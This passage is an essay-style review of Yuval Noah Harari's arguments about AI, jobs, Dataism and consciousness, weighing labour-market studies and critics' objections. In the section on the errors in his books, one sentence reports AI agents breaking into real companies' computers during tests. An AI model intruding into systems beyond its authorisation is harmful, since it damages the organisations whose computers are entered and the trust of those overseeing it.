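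That works for financial advice, where clients want the money, but less well for sport, friendship or a funeral, where people partly want a human being there. It's hard to know how many jobs this could support. Very few people make a living from sprinting, and displaced workers can't pay one another for yoga unless they have income from elsewhere. Harari's point about retraining is stronger, but it suggests hardship for one or two generations rather than a permanent useless class.

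### What the labour-market studies find

The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford published a study of records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work since late 2022, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger at Harvard studied 285,000 American firms and found that those that adopted generative AI employed fewer junior staff than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer.

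Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours up to 2024. Chatbots saved users about 3 per cent of their working time on average, but the data ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than about 1 per cent. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution reported that the mix of American occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT appeared than it had when computers and the internet spread.

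A study Anthropic published in March 2026 falls between these results. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory measured which jobs people were using AI for and found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. They did find tentative evidence that young people were less likely to be hired into exposed occupations. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in the answer, although the finding about young people doesn't serve that interest.

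These findings are compatible, because workers in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce and firms can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone. AI may not be the only cause, since interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic.

American unemployment was 4.4 per cent in December 2025, compared with 7.2 per cent when Frey and Osborne's paper appeared in September 2013. The official rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, as we would expect a useless class to do. But about 80 per cent of Americans aged 25 to 54 had jobs at the end of 2025, up from about 76 per cent in 2013, so there was no useless class by then. Most of this evidence comes from years when AI mainly answered questions and drafted text, though, so we can't learn much from it about agents that finish a day's work on their own.

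### Who would own the algorithms

Harari suggests that a tiny elite might own the algorithms and gather wealth and power on an unprecedented scale, or that the algorithms might become owners themselves. He points out that gods such as Enki and Inanna owned much of Sumer 5,000 years ago, and asks, "If gods can possess land and employ people, why not algorithms?" He adds that the law already treats Toyota and Argentina as persons that can own property and go to court.

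However, priests managed the gods' land, and directors run Toyota. An algorithm that managed its own fund would be new, and governments can refuse to allow it. Utah passed a law in 2024 that bars its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. Harari raised the problem again at Davos in 2026, asking what a country should do if others grant AIs this status, The Christian Post reported. This is a difficulty because companies could register their AIs wherever the law was most permissive. Still, ownership by an elite seems much more likely, since it needs no change in the law.

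How the elite or the state would treat everyone else depends on the last step of Harari's argument, that they would lose their incentive to invest in people. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called this the "intelligence curse" in a 2025 essay series. They compared it to the resource curse, in which rulers who live off oil have little reason to educate their people or listen to them. Equatorial Guinea became rich from oil in the 1990s, but most of its people stayed poor. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, saved much of the money in a public fund.

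So the danger is real, but the outcome depends a lot on how much political power people have before the money arrives. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who vote even though they are little use to an army. Harari could reply that ordinary people might lose the vote once states no longer need them as soldiers and workers.

In 2026 Harari aimed his warnings more directly at technology companies. Nicola Abé interviewed him in Lisbon, and Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026) introduces the interview with his view that people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. An article in The Economist that August set out his economic and political worries. Its Spanish version, La Nación's *Yuval Noah Harari, sobre los peligros económicos y políticos de la IA* (2026), reports that he warned of "technological despotism" and called for urgent regulation.

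In his interview with The Economist that month, he also disagreed with Elon Musk, who had suggested that governments send cheques to people who lose their jobs to AI. Musk expected this to cause no inflation because AI would produce so many more goods. According to ИноСМИ, Harari asked why, in that case, Musk also wanted to save money by cutting aid to Africa. Harari agreed with Musk that money would disappear within ten years, because AI would have taken over finance. He had given a different reason in an interview published by the IMF (2024): companies might trade information directly for goods and services, so that wealth would mean having "a lot of petabytes". Neither reason is very persuasive, since people would still need some way to compare the price of a house with that of a haircut.

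There is some evidence that income is shifting towards owners. Workers' share of American business output fell to about 54 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. But it had been falling since about 2000, long before generative AI. Antonio Minniti, Klaus Prettner and Francesco Venturini looked for a more direct link between AI and workers' share of income in European regions from 2000 to 2017. They found that a doubling of AI innovation in a region, measured by patents, went with a fall of 0.5 to 1.6 per cent in that share. The effect is small, and the patents were for much older kinds of AI.

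AI could instead reduce wage inequality. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped novices far more than experts, which could narrow the pay gap between them. In a 2025 IMF working paper, Emma Rockall, Marina Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli modelled what happens when AI displaces well-paid workers. In their model, wage inequality could fall, but wealth inequality rose substantially because well-paid people also own more shares and gain from higher returns on them. Wealth could therefore become much more concentrated even if most people kept their jobs.

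## Dataism and the claim that organisms are algorithms

Liberal humanists would say that a government must go on supporting people whose work nobody needs, because their lives matter to the people living them. Dataists would see no reason to, since they value people, like everything else, for what they add to data processing.

### From a newspaper column to a creed

The journalist David Brooks introduced the word "data-ism" in a New York Times column of February 2013. He used it for the cultural assumptions that people should measure everything they can, that data lets them see past emotion and ideology, and that it will help them predict the future. Brooks was sceptical, and praised data mainly for correcting mistaken hunches, such as the belief that basketball players have hot streaks.

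Harari turned this into a theory of the universe. He doesn't credit Brooks, as the neuroscientist and evolutionary biologist Darshana Narayanan points out in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (2022), and a blog post, *The New Religion Of Dataism (Another Version Of Man-As-God)*, names Harari as the word's inventor. His version of the creed runs as follows:

1. Organisms are biochemical algorithms, an algorithm being a set of steps for solving problems and making decisions. A baboon that spots bananas near a lion has to weigh its hunger against the distance and the lion's speed. The fear or courage it then feels is the result of the calculation.
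2. A calculation doesn't depend on the material that performs it. Two beads plus two beads make four on a wooden abacus and on a plastic one, so a computer could do anything that a brain does.
3. Societies process data as well. History is the growth of a single system with people as its chips, and it has grown through more processors, more variety among them, more connections and freer movement of information.
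4. The worth of any being is its contribution to that system.
5. The system's final product will be a better one, the "Internet-of-All-Things", which may spread across the galaxy and won't need humans.

To illustrate how societies process data, Harari tells of a Soviet official who visited London in the 1980s and asked to meet the person in charge of the city's bread. There was no such person, because thousands of bakers and shoppers each handled a little of the information. Harari thinks capitalism beat communism because processing information this way worked better than sending it all to one office in Moscow.

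Harari warns that Dataism threatens to do to us "what Homo sapiens has done to all other animals". People built a worldwide network, judged animals by their use to it, and let many of the useless ones die out. Elsewhere in the book, he points out that a horse can recognise faces and jump fences, which a Ford Model T could not do, but cars still replaced horses because cars were better at the few things the economy needed. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. If computers became better than people at processing data, anyone who accepted the Dataist measure of worth would have the same reason to replace people.

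But America has several million horses again, mostly because people enjoy riding them. The horses were lucky to have owners who cared about something besides usefulness, as a strict Dataist would not.

Harari contrasts Dataism with techno-humanism. Techno-humanists agree that Homo sapiens in its present form is finished, but they would use technology to make a better human who could keup with the machines and stay in charge. Techno-humanism would therefore produce the upgraded elite in one version of Harari's comparison, while Dataism would justify handing power to the AI in the other. He sees two problems with techno-humanism. Armies and employers may pay for the upgrades they need, such as one that stops soldiers from hesitating, even if people lose abilities that make life richer. Techno-humanists also want to base what gets built on human desires, but the same technology could change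 those desires.

### Where Harari stands

Harari describes Dataism and questions it. He calls a critical examination of it "the most urgent political and economic project" of the century, and he warns that it could conquer the world even if it is false, as earlier religions did. He ends the book with three questions:

1. Are organisms really only algorithms, and is life only data processing?
2. Is intelligence or consciousness more valuable?
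3. How will society, politics and everyday life change once algorithms that feel nothing understand people better than people understand themselves?

A reviewer in the online journal Public Discourse complains that Harari has left himself no way to ask the first of these questions, because he presents the algorithmic view throughout as settled among biologists. The reviewer also objects that Harari asks what *will* happen when algorithms know us so well, but not whether we would want to live in such a society. Both complaints seem fair. Harari states flatly for much of the book that organisms are algorithms, and a reader who stopped before the last few pages would take this for his own opinion.

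### Are organisms only algorithms?

It is fairly safe to say that brains process information. Philosophers such as Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor argued decades ago that thinking is a kind of computation, and many cognitive scientists still work on that assumption. But Dataists claim that life is nothing more than information processing, and the abacus example supports that claim less than it seems to. A computer that simulates addition really does add, but a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, as the philosopher John Searle pointed out. Similarly, a perfect computer model of a liver wouldn't break down any alcohol. The abacus example can't settle whether consciousness is more like addition or more like rain.

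Harari admits that biologists haven't explained consciousness. He suggests, as a "thought worth thinking", that it may be a by-product of brain activity that does nothing. Public Discourse jokes that he should have credited the book to "The Algorithms formerly known as Yuval Noah Harari". That doesn't show he is wrong, because a book produced by algorithms could still be right, just as a calculator can. A better objection is that people often talk about their experiences, which would be very odd if experiences had no effect on what anyone said.

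Allan McCay, an Australian legal scholar, has written in response to Harari about the value of consciousness and free will. Harari argues that events in the brain are either random or determined by earlier events, so no choice is free. Many philosophers would reply that a choice is free if it follows from a person's own reasons and would have changed had those reasons been different. A brain that ran on algorithms could meet that standard. Even if nobody has free will, people still feel pain, so liberal humanists would keep at least their belief in the value of consciousness.

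Moulaison's *Dialektik des Dataismus; or, a Critical Examination of the “Dataist” Moment* divides Dataism into claims about being, knowledge and politics: that everything is fundamentally computation, that processing huge amounts of data gives objective knowledge, and that information should flow freely. Moulaison thinks these claims presuppose one another, but someone can easily accept one without the others. A neuroscientist can believe that every brain is a computer and still think that a child matters more than a data centre. No experiment on brains could show that a being's worth is its contribution to data processing.

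Brooks's basketball example illustrates what is wrong with the claim about knowledge. The original researchers compared how often players scored after a hit and after a miss, and found no hot streaks. In 2018 the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found a bias in that method. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin three times and works out the share of heads among the tosses that come straight after a head. Averaged over all the sequences that have such a toss, the share is 5/12, not 1/2. A player who scores equally often after a hit and after a miss is therefore doing better after hits than chance would predict. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this bias, they reached the opposite conclusion from the same data, by then more than 30 years old, and found streaks in the original shooting experiment.

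Moulaison warns that people who treat society as a data-processing system will reduce government to technical management. Citizens could then report faults in the system but not ask for a different one. This danger is real, but it comes from the Dataist view of politics and would remain even if organisms weren't algorithms.

It's also unclear how anyone would measure a being's contribution. The Dataist in *Homo Deus* argues that humans surpass chickens because they absorb more data and process it better, so a computer that did both better than humans would surpass humans. In *Current Affairs*, Narayanan replies that chickens have better vision than we do, with cone cells for violet light, which we lack, and special receptors for tracking movement. So there is no single scale on which to rank processors, and any ranking depends on what somebody wants done. She is less convincing when she argues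 that living things can't be mere algorithms because they reshape their surroundings, as beavers do, since a robot running an algorithm could also build a dam.

### Intelligence without consciousness

In *On Homo Deus*, Hanson objects to the idea that intelligence is decoupling from consciousness, because his ems (human brains copied into software) would have both. If consciousness comes from what brain cells compute, an em would feel things as the original person did.

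If organisms are only algorithms and the material makes no difference, as Harari holds, then it is hard to deny that the right program would be conscious. He can still say, and roughly does, that there may be several routes to superintelligence and only some of them go through consciousness. Whether intelligence decouples from consciousness then depends on which machines people build, and so far they have made much more progress with AI than with brain emulations. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

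One of Hanson's readers remarked that no known animal is very intelligent but obviously unconscious. This is some reason to doubt that intelligence can be decoupled from consciousness, but evolution may have taken just one of several possible routes to intelligence.

Whether current AI systems feel anything is an open question, partly because scientists don't agree on what makes humans conscious. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two leading theories, in which researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. The results contradicted important predictions of both. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, in which case computation alone would not produce it. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues take seriously the possibility that computation is enough, and they check AI systems for features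 that various theories link to consciousness, such as a workspace that shares information across the whole system. Their checks are informative only if computation is enough and one of those theories is right.

Asking an AI system whether it feels anything doesn't help much, because it has learned from human writing how people describe their feelings. In October 2025 Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tried to get around this problem by inserting the pattern for a particular concept into a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that a model can report on its own internal states, but a thermostat with a display can do that too, and Lindsey didn't claim to have found consciousness. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that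 treats the model's moral status as uncertain. Harari may be right that machines are becoming intelligent without feeling anything, but nobody has a test that could confirm it.

### Do algorithms know us better than we do?

Harari's best evidence that algorithms could know people better than people know themselves is a 2015 study by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell. They had 86,220 volunteers fill in a personality questionnaire and trained a program to predict the results from the volunteers' Facebook likes. The program's predictions were more accurate than a work colleague's with 10 likes, a family member's with 150, and a spouse's with 300.

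But the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the volunteers' own answers. The program's ratings had an average correlation of 0.56 with those answers, compared with 0.49 for friends' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Because the volunteers' answers were the standard, this test couldn't show that the program knew them better than they knew themselves. The study has some better evidence for Harari, since likes predicted a few other things, such as substance use, better than the volunteers' personality scores did.

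Narayanan doubts that sensors could reveal feelings at all. A pounding heart might be caused by an old enemy, a new lover or too much coffee. This is a good objection to the bracelet Harari imagined during the pandemic, which would track only temperature, blood pressure and heart rate. The objection is weaker against a system that also processes someone's messages and detects who has just walked into the room.

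### How much the errors matter

The Economist's 2016 review called *Homo Deus* "a glib work" and accused Harari of scientific name-dropping. Narayanan lists more specific errors. In *Sapiens*, Harari describes chimpanzees fighting cheetahs, though the two live in different parts of Africa, and says that all monkeys have languages. She also cites his optimism about epidemics in *Homo Deus*, which covid-19 soon undermined.

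Another of her complaints, unlike the one about cheetahs, bears on Dataism. Harari writes that Dataism "has already conquered most of the scientific establishment", but his footnote cites four books, three of them by non-scientists. He needs the authority of science because he uses it to argue that liberal humanism rests on a mistake. The online essay *Are we algorithms* similarly criticises him for blurring the line between speculation and established fact.

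In Harari's partial defence, he asks readers to treat his scenarios as possibilities, as the Financial Times noted, and he could have cited serious philosophers who hold that minds compute. Narayanan also made a poor forecast. She dismissed his warnings about AI as a "false crisis" and quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who had called machines with cognitive autonomy science fiction for the foreseeable future. Four years later, AI agents were breaking into real companies' computers during tests.

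### From data to words

In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, Harari recalls his warning in *Homo Deus* that humans might dissolve in the flow of data like a clump of earth in a river. He still treats history as the growth of networks that connect people through information. But he rejects what he calls the naive view, in which more information leads to truth, and truth leads to wisdom and power. He points out that printing presses spread Copernicus's work on the planets but also a manual for hunting witches, which sold far better. In a talk transcribed in *Yuval Harari : 情報の摂取制限(ダイエット)が必要だ。"The Atlantic"を読め* (2024), he said most people now need "an information diet".

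So Harari now openly opposes the Dataist demand for the free flow of information, which he had mostly just described in *Homo Deus*. He argues that networks need ways to find and correct their own mistakes, as scientists do when they check each other's results. This also weakens the Dataist account of history, because a network can grow larger and more powerful even while most of its members hold false beliefs, such as a belief in witches. The historian Immerwahr criticised the method in *Yuval Noah Harari’s Apocalyptic Vision*, writing that Harari "boils all of history down to bullet points".

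By 2026 Harari was talking less about data and more about language. At Davos in January he argued that AI would take over laws, books and religions because they consist of words, according to Digital Watch's summary of the session. Boston Global Forum's *Yuval Noah Harari at WEF Davos 2026* (2026) describes his worry about AI reshaping the shared language that holds institutions together. In London that October, according to The Nerve, he said that every person must now ask, "am I made of words, or of something beyond words?" He seems to answer the second question at the end of *Homo Deus* in favour of consciousness, since whatever lies beyond words would presumably have to be felt.

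The claim about words conflates writing a text with having authority over people. An AI can draft a law, but the law binds people because a parliament passed it and the courts enforce it. Even if an AI knew every commentary on the Bible, believers would still have to decide whether to accept its reading. They may well accept it, since people already ask chatbots for legal and spiritual advice. A judge who relies on an AI's summary of a case has given up some authority even though the law hasn't changed.

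The Slovenian philosopher Žižek (2026), in *HARARI’S 2030s*, accepts that humanity as we have known it is ending, but asks whether language that no subject speaks "still function[s] as language". He also doubts that language is only calculation and the expression of emotion. To the claim that AI knows us better than we know ourselves, he answers that we have never known ourselves well, because we have an unconscious. He thinks human freedom rests on what Freud called the death drive, and leaves open how far AI has anything similar. In the Spanish version, *La década de 2030 según Harari* (2026), he goes on to discuss the blurring of reality and fiction, arguing that the brain has always built its own picture of the world, but that technology increasingly manipulates this picture on purpose.

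It's hard to see how anyone could test a machine for a death drive. His question about language is more useful because it distinguishes producing sentences from meaning them. If only a subject can mean something, AI hasn't mastered language in the full sense, and Harari overstates what it has taken over. The danger would remain, though, because a chatbot's bad advice can ruin someone whether or not anybody meant it.
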